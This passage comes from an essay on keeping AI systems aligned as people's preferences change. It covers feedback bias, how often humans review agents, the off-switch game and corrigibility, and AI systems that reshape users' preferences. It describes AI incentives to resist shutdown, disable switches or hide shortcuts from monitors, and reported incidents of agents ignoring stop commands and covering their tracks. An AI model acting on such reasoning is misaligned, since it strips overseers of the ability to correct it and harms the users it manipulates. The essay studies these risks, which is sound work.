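But this argument has a gap. Suppose that long investigative reports make up the biased 5% of cases. One reader prefers them to lighter stories, and her ratings favour them 60% of the time. Another prefers lighter stories but likes to think of herself as serious, so her ratings also favour the investigations 60% of the time and match her true preference only 40% of the time. Because both readers produce the same pattern of ratings, a system could collect a million ratings without learning which reader it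 serves.

Gaikwad's proof uses a count of how often comparisons favour the truly better option, but the system can't compute that count without first identifying which option is better. Even if it can identify the biased cases, it also needs some evidence from outside the biased channel, such as whether the reader finishes the investigations or what she says about them a month later. Theorem 1 remains true but understates the problem, because the loss may not fall at all as comparisons accumulate.

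The model also assumes that cases arrive independently from an unchanging distribution, that the biased group never changes and that the bias has a constant size, so it does not cover preference drift. Outside the biased group, it treats each comparison as a coin toss. Gaikwad describes simulations that could test the theory but reports no results from them. The distinction between scarce and biased feedback still matters for premise 4, because people can strengthen scarce feedback by giving more, while more of the same biased feedback makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

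### Why the same error does more harm in a faster or more capable system

The models so far measure how far a system is from what a person wants, but the harm also depends on how much the system does while it is wrong. If a purchasing agent works from a list that its owner would have changed on Monday, and she doesn't check it until Friday, every order in those four days is outdated. An agent that places ten orders a day will have placed 40 of them, and one that places a thousand a day will have placed 4,000. This is why, under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule, a system twice as fast needs reviews twice as often.

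When later work builds on earlier work, the harm can grow faster than the number of actions. If a programmer changes a requirement after an agent has written one file, the agent rewrites that file. If forty other files already depend on it, the agent may have to check or rewrite those too. Some actions, such as deleting a backup, can't be undone the way an order can be cancelled or returned.

More capable systems are also better at finding the cases where their objective is wrong. Gaikwad models this by letting the system select cases more often the higher their score, where λ measures how strongly it optimises. Suppose all cases would have equal scores, but biased feedback makes the scores of 5% of them one unit too high. The share of biased cases among those the system selects is then 0.05*e*^λ ÷ (0.05*e*^λ + 0.95). It is 5% when the system doesn't optimise at all (λ = 0), 13% when λ =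 1, 51% when λ = 3 and 89% when λ = 5. The feedback's accuracy is the same at every λ, but a strong optimiser mostly selects cases where the feedback is wrong. This holds only if the biased cases tend to have higher scores, because stronger optimisation will avoid them if their scores are too low.

Capability can also reduce harm. If a user mentions a broken leg, a better system may infer that their cycling plan is out of date. It may also ask before doing something expensive. With the same feedback, a more capable system may be more or less dangerous, depending on whether its ability to notice changes improves as quickly as its ability to act.

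### How much agents can do between reviews

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest tasks public models can complete half the time now take a person 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year. If people gave agents the longest tasks the agents could handle and reviewed only the result, the amount of work that depended on each review would grow just as fast.

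The trend in task lengths is more certain than the lengths themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam doubts that these lengths apply to ordinary work at all. He compares estimates extrapolated from METR's tasks with figures on research work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

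The number of hours a task would take a person also doesn't measure how long a model works on it without supervision. A model may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a person would, which leaves less time for anyone's wishes to change, and people can interrupt it.

### How often people check

Most agents have worked for much shorter stretches than they could. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds. Long stretches were rare, but they got longer between October and January, when the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

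As people gained experience with the agent, they largely went from approving its actions in advance to relying on their ability to interrupt it. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

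Only 5% of these interruptions were to change the requirements. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Combined with the interruption rates, these figures imply that people interrupted to change what they wanted in between one in 400 and one in 220 stretches. They may have changed their minds more often, since someone can wait 45 seconds and type a new request instead of interrupting. Waiting becomes a worse substitute for interrupting as the stretches get longer.

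Supervision was also weaker on harder tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. But Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and only 0.8% of actions by other companies' agents appeared to be irreversible. Claude itself made all these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any checks that people made outside its systems.

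Even when people review each action, they may not pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 13.6% blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so asking more often made each answer less accurate. In the digest model, frequency and accuracy were separate quantities, but people have limited attention, so a developer who increases one can reduce the other.

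What the agent asks about also seems to matter. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of requests for permission. A plan describes what the agent will achieve, so a user can compare it with what they currently want. A user can rarely tell from a request to run one command whether the whole project is still worth doing. But users also reject bad plans, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they changed their minds.

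Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans have used an automated check by default instead of asking the user for each permission. In the experiment, that check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic published these results to justify the change. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people who are may be more careful.

Records of code review show a similar loss of scrutiny. Programmers usually submit work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before they are added to the program. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79% of accepted pull requests written jointly by people and AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a smaller difference. People reviewed AI-assisted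 pull requests less often than others by a median of 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For both kinds of pull request, reviewers now write about half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024.

### A company where less review did not bring more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and by then AI had written about 90% of them. The company also reviewed less of its code, so it should have seen more mistakes if weaker feedback always caused more harm.

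The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

Yet the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. These findings are evidence against a simple version of premise 4, in which every reduction in human review causes a matching increase in harm.

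The reversal rate is weaker evidence about total harm. He and colleagues estimate that pull requests per developer rose about 1.8 times while reversals rose about 1.4 times, so there were more reversals even though a smaller share of pull requests was reversed. Some serious problems, such as code that is hard to maintain, may not lead to a reversal for years. Developers may also have given AI the safer changes. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out harm that appears more slowly.

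The company also kept some human feedback. Automated reviewers replaced some of the human ones, but the developers who used AI still chose the tasks and could correct the results before submitting them. If a developer's goals changed, they could update their instructions to the AI whether or not a colleague later reviewed the code. The change mainly weakened a second person's check on whether the code was right. The study did not measure how often the code served a goal that the company had already dropped.

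## Whether an AI has reason to accept correction

Premise 5 is that the system accepts correction. A stop button or a complaint helps only if the system leaves the button working and acts on the complaint. A system that plans ahead to score well on an objective may have a reason to disable the button or ignore the complaint.

### Why a system might protect its current estimate

Suppose Avery's household robot estimates that she wants herbal tea every morning, and scores tea at 10 and coffee at 0. There is a 30% chance that she will switch to coffee next month, and if she does, she will tell the robot. The robot can stay open to her corrections or block them, for instance by turning off its microphone. The table gives the robot's expected score per morning next month for each choice.

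| How the robot scores next month's drinks | Corrections open | Corrections blocked |
|---|---|---|
| By its present estimate, that tea is best | 7 | 10 |
| By what Avery wants next month | 10 | 7 |

In the first row, the robot's predictions allow for Avery changing her mind, but it still scores coffee by today's estimate of her taste. Any future in which she gets coffee therefore counts as a failure, and the way to prevent that is to stop her from correcting the robot. Better predictions of her taste would not help. The simplest system that learns from feedback also belongs in the first row, because it updates its estimate regularly and always maximises the latest one. After each update, it would have the same reason to prevent changes to the new estimate as it had with the old one.

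*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) responds to some people's argument that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The paper cites Stephen Omohundro's argument that self-preservation is a useful step towards most goals, and Stuart Russell's shorter version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

*The alignment stability problem* extends the argument from survival to goals, claiming that a sufficiently intelligent agent that chooses actions by their consequences will try to keep its goals from changing. A commenter objected that intelligent people seem more willing than others to change their goals. The author replied that people mostly change subgoals and keep a central goal, such as being happy.

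That reply also suggests a remedy. If the robot's central goal is to give Avery what she wants, and tea is only its current belief about what that is, her correction helps it reach its goal (second row of the table).

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this remedy as a game between a robot and a person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know how much a particular action is worth to her. It moves first and has three options. It can act immediately and bypass her, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as a game of incomplete information because only the person knows the action's value.

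Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, and its incentive to defer is the difference, 4.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. If the person never errs, the robot's incentive to defer is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot loses nothing by waiting for her decision, which gives it information about the action, and more information can't make a choice worse on average.

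The result depends on a link between her decision and the value of the action. If lightning had an even chance of shutting the robot down while it waited, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would have good reason to protect itself. Unlike lightning, a person is more likely to shut the robot down when the action is bad.

But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, so deferring is worth less than acting when *e* exceeds 0.4. This threshold is lower for a more confident robot.

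| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person never errs | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot defers as long as the person makes mistakes less often than the robot expects to. A robot that is completely certain will defer only to a person who never makes mistakes (Corollary 1 in the paper).

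Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool alone. They think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of how well the car is doing it.

A single error rate is also too crude, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper therefore models the probability that the person allows an action worth *U* as 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, the person decides wrongly about 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and 45% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1.

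If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 gives its incentive to defer as

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot expects to gain because her overrides depend on the action's value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her overrides were random. If her decisions do not depend on the action's value, the first term is zero and the robot never benefits from deferring.

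### Whether changing objectives renew the uncertainty

The off-switch game models a single decision, but a robot that serves someone for months keeps learning about her, so its confidence rises and its reason to defer shrinks. Preference drift counteracts this, because what the robot learned in January may no longer be true in June.

Suppose Avery's robot is 95% confident that she wants tea and knows that 10% of what she tells it is mistaken. With the same stakes as in the game, the robot does better not to defer, because she is wrong more often than it expects to be. Now suppose the robot also knows that each week there is a 5% chance that she switches between tea and coffee. If it hears nothing from her, its confidence falls to 90.5% after one week, 86% after two and 80% after four. From the second week on, it does better to defer. A robot that assumes her taste is fixed stays at 95% and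 never defers, however long it goes without hearing from her.

The two robots also interpret the same words differently. After four weeks, Avery says she doesn't want tea. The robot that assumes her taste is fixed still puts the chance that she wants tea at 68%, so it treats her remark as a slip and brings tea. The robot that allows for drift puts the chance at 30% and stops bringing it.

A long record makes the difference larger. Suppose both robots start with even odds, and Avery then approves of tea on ten mornings in a row. For the robot that assumes her taste is fixed, the odds in favour of tea rise to about 3.5 billion to one, and she would have to object ten times to bring them back to even. For the robot that allows a 5% chance of change from one morning to the next, two objections are enough. A designer who leaves drift out of the model can therefore produce a system that becomes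 harder to correct the longer it serves someone.

A system that models drift must also treat what the person says now as evidence that she has changed. A robot could predict changes in Avery's taste accurately and still aim to satisfy the taste she had in January. It would have a reason to resist her later instructions, much as a friend might hold someone to a diet. It could also blame every objection on tiredness or someone else's influence. These explanations are sometimes right, as they might be for the woman who ordered a burger after a bad day, so a designer can't simply rule them out.

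Scoring drinks by what Avery will want next month, as in the second row of the first table, doesn't remove every bad incentive either. The robot could gain by changing what she wants, which is a different problem from resisting her.

### How deference can end too early

An uncertain system will not always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as it would if it replaced all the possible reward functions with their average. In the illustration, the action's average value is +2, so a robot that expects to learn nothing from the person will act, even though it estimates a 40% chance of doing harm. A system can stop deferring while it is still very unsure if it has already learned everything it expects to learn from people.

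The robot may also find another source of information. Suppose it can consult records that show whether the action is good with 98% accuracy, while the person is right 90% of the time. If it disables the switch, reads the records and then decides, its expected payoff is 5.8, compared with 5 if it defers. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that the person's decision is the only source of information in its game.

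If the robot's estimates are correct, bypassing the person in these cases makes her better off on average, but wrong estimates can make her worse off. Suppose the robot is 95% confident in an action when the evidence justifies only 60%, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot estimates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts, when acting is actually worth 2 and deferring 5. The same loss occurs if the robot is correctly 60% confident but thinks the person errs 45% of the time, because deferring then seems worth only 1.5. Either way, the robot's mistake keeps her from stopping bad actions, most of which she would have caught.

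More evidence may not correct such a mistake. Suppose the system on the recommender site is unsure only about how its designers weigh revenue against engagement. It never considers that they might care about diversity, so it can't learn this from anything they do. When they try to stop it because diversity has collapsed, it finds no good reason for their decision and concludes that they are unreliable.

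Designers could strengthen a system's incentive to defer by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They find that the person gets the most value when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence, and conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct.

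Overconfidence and underconfidence can lead to losses of different sizes. In the example, the person loses 3 points when the robot is overconfident. If the robot should be 95% confident but acts as if it were 60% confident, it defers and she gets 8.5 points instead of 9. This leaves out the time she spends answering, which could easily be a greater loss than the half point if the robot asks about every cup of tea.

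### Accepting correction as a requirement

Developers can require the system to accept correction regardless of what it calculates. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

To compare the two approaches, suppose the robot in the example is 95% confident and the person errs 10% of the time. If the robot's confidence is justified, a rule that it must always defer loses half a point. If the evidence justifies only 60% confidence, the rule gains 3 points. So the rule is worth having if there is more than a one in seven chance that the robot is overconfident in this way. A robot that took the same chance into account would lower its confidence and defer without any rule. The argument for a rule is that developers cannot rely on a system to make this adjustment correctly.

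It is difficult to turn the requirement into something a system will follow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky with taking a first step towards formalising the problem in 2015. They showed how to add to a utility function so that the agent is indifferent to shutdown. For example, if the agent expects a utility of 9 from carrying on, it also receives 9 when a person switches it off, so it gains nothing by disabling the switch.

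A robot compensated for being shut down also loses nothing by disabling its off switch. If the switch's cable lies across its shortest route, saving one second is reason enough to cut it. The compensation must also be exact. If the right amount is 9, the robot has a reason to resist shutdown at 8.9 and a reason to get itself switched off at 9.1. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an uncertain robot with a reliable person has a reason to keep the switch working, because it benefits from what the person knows.

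Interruptions can also distort what a system learns. A robot that people often stop on its way to the garden might learn to avoid the garden, or to avoid people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a partial solution by Orseau and Armstrong, who showed that if interruptions are not too frequent, some learning methods still find the behaviour that would be best for the given reward if nobody interfered. This result does not give the system a reason to permit interruptions.

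Another difficulty is that the system usually has other objectives. *The alignment stability problem* favours corrigibility as a way to notice and reverse changes in an agent's goals, but points out that the agent must balance it against its other objectives. If the agent gives accepting correction a fixed value, a valuable enough task could outweigh it. But an agent that puts correction above everything else has to obey even a mistaken correction, such as the toddler pressing the car's stop button.

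A strict requirement that an AI accept correction has to specify whose corrections count. A later note to the essay considers AI that follows instructions, which would let people monitor the system and correct changes in its values. But this could leave competing people in charge of several very powerful systems. The problem of whose instructions to follow already exists on a small scale, as when customers talked the office vending agent into giving away goods.

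### What developers require and what they test

In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models that takes the second approach. Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, as BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports. They must also communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure.

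The last rule addresses the incentive to protect a task from interruption. Suppose finishing a task scores 10 and there is a 30% chance that someone will try to stop it. The system's expected score is 7 if it allows the interruption and 10 if it resists. If a task finished by resisting counts as a failure and scores 0, the system does better to allow the interruption.

In training, however, developers can give that 0 only when they notice the resistance. If they noticed it 20% of the time, resisting would still score 8 on average. They would need to notice it more than 30% of the time to remove the incentive to resist. This is a realistic concern. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the incident "a warning shot".

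The draft also bars models from widening a task's goals on their own, according to Huxiu's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026), a Chinese article on Microsoft's emphasis on human control. This matters for correction because a robot has little to gain by staying switched on if its task is to make one cup of tea, but much more if it has expanded the task to every future breakfast. Huxiu adds that Microsoft is willing to give up some generality and autonomy for control. The off-switch game also implies that oversight involves a similar trade-off.

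Microsoft's draft code of conduct states what the company intends, so it provides no evidence yet about how models behave. In September, Microsoft was not using it to train models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company planned to consult the public, publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use that version to guide development from 2027.

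Evidence about behaviour has to come from tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the risk of losing control separately from the model's alignment, and includes cheating and overreach in the alignment assessment. It also finds that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but that people remain involved. This matters for premise 5 because someone has to be there to give a correction.

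Good behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret. A model might leave its monitoring alone because it has no reason to interfere, because training has taught it not to, or because it recognises the test. These explanations lead to different predictions about a more capable model with more to gain from interfering. A model that tolerates monitoring might still resist a change to its objective.

Some corrections could hide the behaviour they are meant to stop. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them. In the second case, the model would appear to have accepted the correction, but the developer could no longer see the shortcuts in its reasoning.

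A system can also fail to stop without any reason to resist. When the alignment director at Meta told an agent to stop deleting her email, it carried on. The agent may have been protecting its objective, but it would also have carried on if the command never reached the part of the system that chooses actions. Making the agent uncertain about its objective would not fix that fault. The fix is a switch that works independently of the agent, as killing the process on her computer did.

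## Preferences that the AI itself has influenced

A person can sincerely approve of an AI system's work because the system has changed what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health would satisfy her more than encouraging healthy habits. So it soothes her worries, and Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied.

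If the assistant asked for Alice's feedback every day, her answers would be prompt and accurate, but they would not correct the assistant, because they would reflect a change in her preferences that it had caused. Premise 6, that the system does not shape the feedback it receives, can fail in this way. Asking her more often could make things worse, since the assistant would learn more from each answer about what soothes her.

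Developers can't solve this by forbidding all influence. A dietitian might also persuade Alice that worrying about food does her more harm than an occasional burger, and people use tutoring and therapy software because they want to change.

### A model in which the system can change the scores

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task with a set of world states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues propose a model that adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*; θ), which scores action *a* in world state *s*. The rule for how actions change the state becomes *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that an action leads to a new world state *s*′ and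 a new cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore change both the world and how the person will score the next action.

In this model, a system influences someone if their cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores best on it involves such influence. The definition also covers influence that is only a side effect.

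Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the person's preferences in every cognitive state they could reach. Knowing exactly what the person would want in each state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because those preferences conflict and someone has to decide which ones to judge the system by.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which make him a conspiracy theorist for as long as it keeps showing them. At first, Bob scores each step with a conspiracy theory at −100 and each step without one at +10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores each step with one at +100 and each step without one at −100. The table adds up the scores over ten steps.

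| Who scores the ten steps | System never shows them | System always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

The best policy differs between the first two rows, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. The third row shows what happens when the system learns from current feedback, such as clicks. It loses 100 points on the first showing but earns 100 on each later one. Over two steps, it scores 20 points by leaving Bob alone and 0 by converting him. Over three, it scores 30 by leaving him alone and 100 by converting him. Many recommender systems are vulnerable to this problem because they learn by trial and error to maximise engagement, which comes at each moment from users as they are then.

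Even if Bob's scores are right, concluding that he is better off overall as a conspiracy theorist assumes that scores from different versions of a person can be added together. Another example in the paper makes that assumption hard to accept. In it, a person always wants the system to leave them alone. At first, they score being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they score both 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns the system 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system earns more by influencing the person because this raises their later scores, even though they object to the influence both before and after it.

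Carroll and colleagues give a case with the same numbers as Bob's, but in which it seems less clear that the person's original preferences should decide. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she scores nudges at +100 and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would approve of the nudge but not of converting Bob. If they are right, no rule based only on the scores can give the right answer in both cases. Developers could distinguish the cases by describing each more fully, but they would have to know which further facts matter and how to obtain them.

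### Derek the poet

Developers might try to remove an AI system's incentive to influence a person's preferences by scoring everything against the person's initial preferences. If the system isn't rewarded for satisfying later preferences, it seems to have no incentive to change them.

Optimizing for a person's original preferences can still lead an AI system to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 at every step. According to his original preferences, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep encouraging him indefinitely, because he can't get what he first wanted without his preferences changing.

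Carroll and colleagues count this as a failure because the assistant keeps Derek unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has. They acknowledge that such verdicts are value judgements. Derek's case is less clear than Bob's, since Derek's original ambition did not depend on being happy, and some people would rather write good poems than enjoy writing them.

### Lock-in

Using the original preferences can also cause lock-in, where a system holds people to their earlier preferences or stops them from revising their preferences. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences. By those preferences, the system's best strategy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he loses interest, to draw him back in, whatever he now says he wants.

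A system can also lock in preferences by keeping people away from new experiences. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe, a player enjoys delivering finished dishes but doesn't care about putting onions in the pot. Players come to enjoy whatever they do, so this player would start to enjoy adding onions after adding just one. A robot partner that maximises the player's original preferences therefore has a reason to block the way to the onions, even when adding one would raise the team's score. The player never objects, because they don't know that they would come to enjoy adding onions.

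Periodic retraining works when people's preferences change for reasons unrelated to the system, but it can fail when the system has helped to keep those preferences in place. If developers ask Bob again while he is a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories. The new reward model will match the old one, and the system will keep him a conspiracy theorist until the developers next ask. Each round of feedback will make the system appear to be serving him well.

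To break this cycle, developers need evidence of what Bob wants when the system isn't influencing him. They could use what he said before he encountered the system, or ask him again after some time without it. Asking him later would work in this example because Bob returns to his original views when the showings stop, but it would not work for someone whom the system had changed permanently.

### How far ahead the system plans

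The system gains from converting Bob only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so a shorter planning horizon would protect him. In other cases, a short horizon causes the harm. Suppose a user scores an ordinary article at 5 and a clickbait article at 8, but trusts the site less after clickbait and scores every later article at 1. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over three steps, three ordinary articles earn 15 points, while starting with clickbait earns only 10. But the system still scores highest by showing clickbait at the last step, because it doesn't count the loss of trust that follows.

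Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, optimizing over a long period gives a system an incentive to influence people. Their Theorem 1 covers a person with two possible cognitive states. The system can move the person from one state to the other but not back, and each action has only one possible result. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after influencing the person than it ever could otherwise, then every best policy over a long enough period influences the person.

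Changing a recommender's planning horizon can replace one kind of influence with another. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender that plans further ahead might also learn to raise engagement by forming addictive habits, which a system planning one step ahead could never learn. Carroll and colleagues present this as a possibility and say nobody yet knows how often real recommenders learn such strategies.

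Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time, based on how much each would add to watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results leads to the same policy as planning the whole session.

### Eight candidate objectives

Since no horizon is safe in every case, Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the preferences used to score the system's actions.

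| Preferences that score the actions | Rationale | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each step (real-time reward) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards converting Bob |
| Those the person has at the end (final reward) | People often judge best in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection, and rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
| Those the person had at the start (initial reward) | The system should have no reason to change later preferences | Causes lock-in and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
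| Those the person would have had without the system (natural shifts reward) | People can still develop in their own way | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that path, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Those at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop (constrained real-time reward) | Rules out influence completely | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| Those at the current step, with no regard for later steps (myopic reward) | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change it | Rewards clickbait and makes the system less capable |
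| One version chosen in advance (privileged reward) | Some versions of a person judge better than others | Someone has to choose the version, and pursuing its goals may change the person anyway |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must rank the system at least as high as inaction (ParetoUD) | No version of the person ends up worse off | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

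For Bob, Derek, Diana and the clickbait reader, the constrained objective and ParetoUD both select inaction. ParetoUD does so because every version of the person has a veto. The initial Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, but tired Diana also vetoes the nudge. The more ways a person could change, the more vetoes there are. Inaction always passes ParetoUD's test, because the test compares each policy with inaction.

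The constrained objective has a different problem because most useful actions change what people want next. If an assistant recommends a good novel, the reader may want more by the same author. Under a strict ban on influence, the assistant couldn't recommend the novel unless the reader would have developed the same taste without the recommendation.

It isn't always clear what inaction means, either. A recommender, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. They also suggest that when no action is clearly good for every version of a person, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. This seems like sound advice for a conspiracy recommender, but it would also count against Diana's trainer and much of education and therapy.

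### Earlier, present and later selves

Philosophers discussed conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves long before these became a problem for AI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and which only his wife can revoke. He then makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. By middle age his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke it. Alice's assistant is in a similar position to the wife when Alice first orders fast food, except that the wife did nothing to weaken her husband's ideals.

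The best reason to follow a person's earlier self is that the system hadn't yet influenced it. Another is that some people make plans because they expect to be tempted later. But someone who has learned from experience shouldn't be bound forever by what they wanted before they had it, and a system that always sided with the earlier self would ignore many of the sincere corrections that ongoing feedback exists to provide.

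A person's current preferences matter because the person has to live with what the system does now, and because respecting their autonomy usually means respecting their current decisions. Their later preferences are informed by how those decisions turned out, but the system may also have influenced those preferences more, because longer use gives it more opportunity to shape the person's judgement.

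In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which decisions maximise a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. Suppose both versions of Bob get weight, whichever one he ends up being. Over ten steps, the original Bob prefers no conspiracy theories by 1,100 points, and the conspiracy theorist prefers them by 2,000. The system should then leave Bob alone only if the original Bob has more than about 65% of the weight.

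Developers who use the average still have to choose the weights. They also have to decide whether to count a version of Bob who will exist only because the system creates him. If future selves gain weight by coming into existence, a system can get the decision it favors by creating selves that agree with it. A person choosing a career also affects which future self will exist, but doesn't usually choose the career to get better ratings from that self.

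Carroll and colleagues suspect that there may be no single correct answer. They remain cautiously optimistic because people who haven't settled the question still find broadly acceptable ways to help friends and relatives who are changing.

### Which changes are legitimate

Developers could ask whether a change in preferences came about in an acceptable way, instead of choosing one self. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. Two of the eight objectives already contain simple tests of legitimacy. Under the constrained objective, a change is acceptable only if it would have happened anyway, and under ParetoUD, only if every version of the person is at least as well off. The nudge that Diana later appreciates fails both tests.

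Another test uses the person's own wishes about how they may change, which philosophers call meta-preferences. Someone might tell an assistant to argue with them about politics but leave their religion alone. Alice's first request was also partly about how the assistant should treat her future preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because each reward function scores actions and not changes from one cognitive state to another. Meta-preferences can also change, so a system might influence those first.

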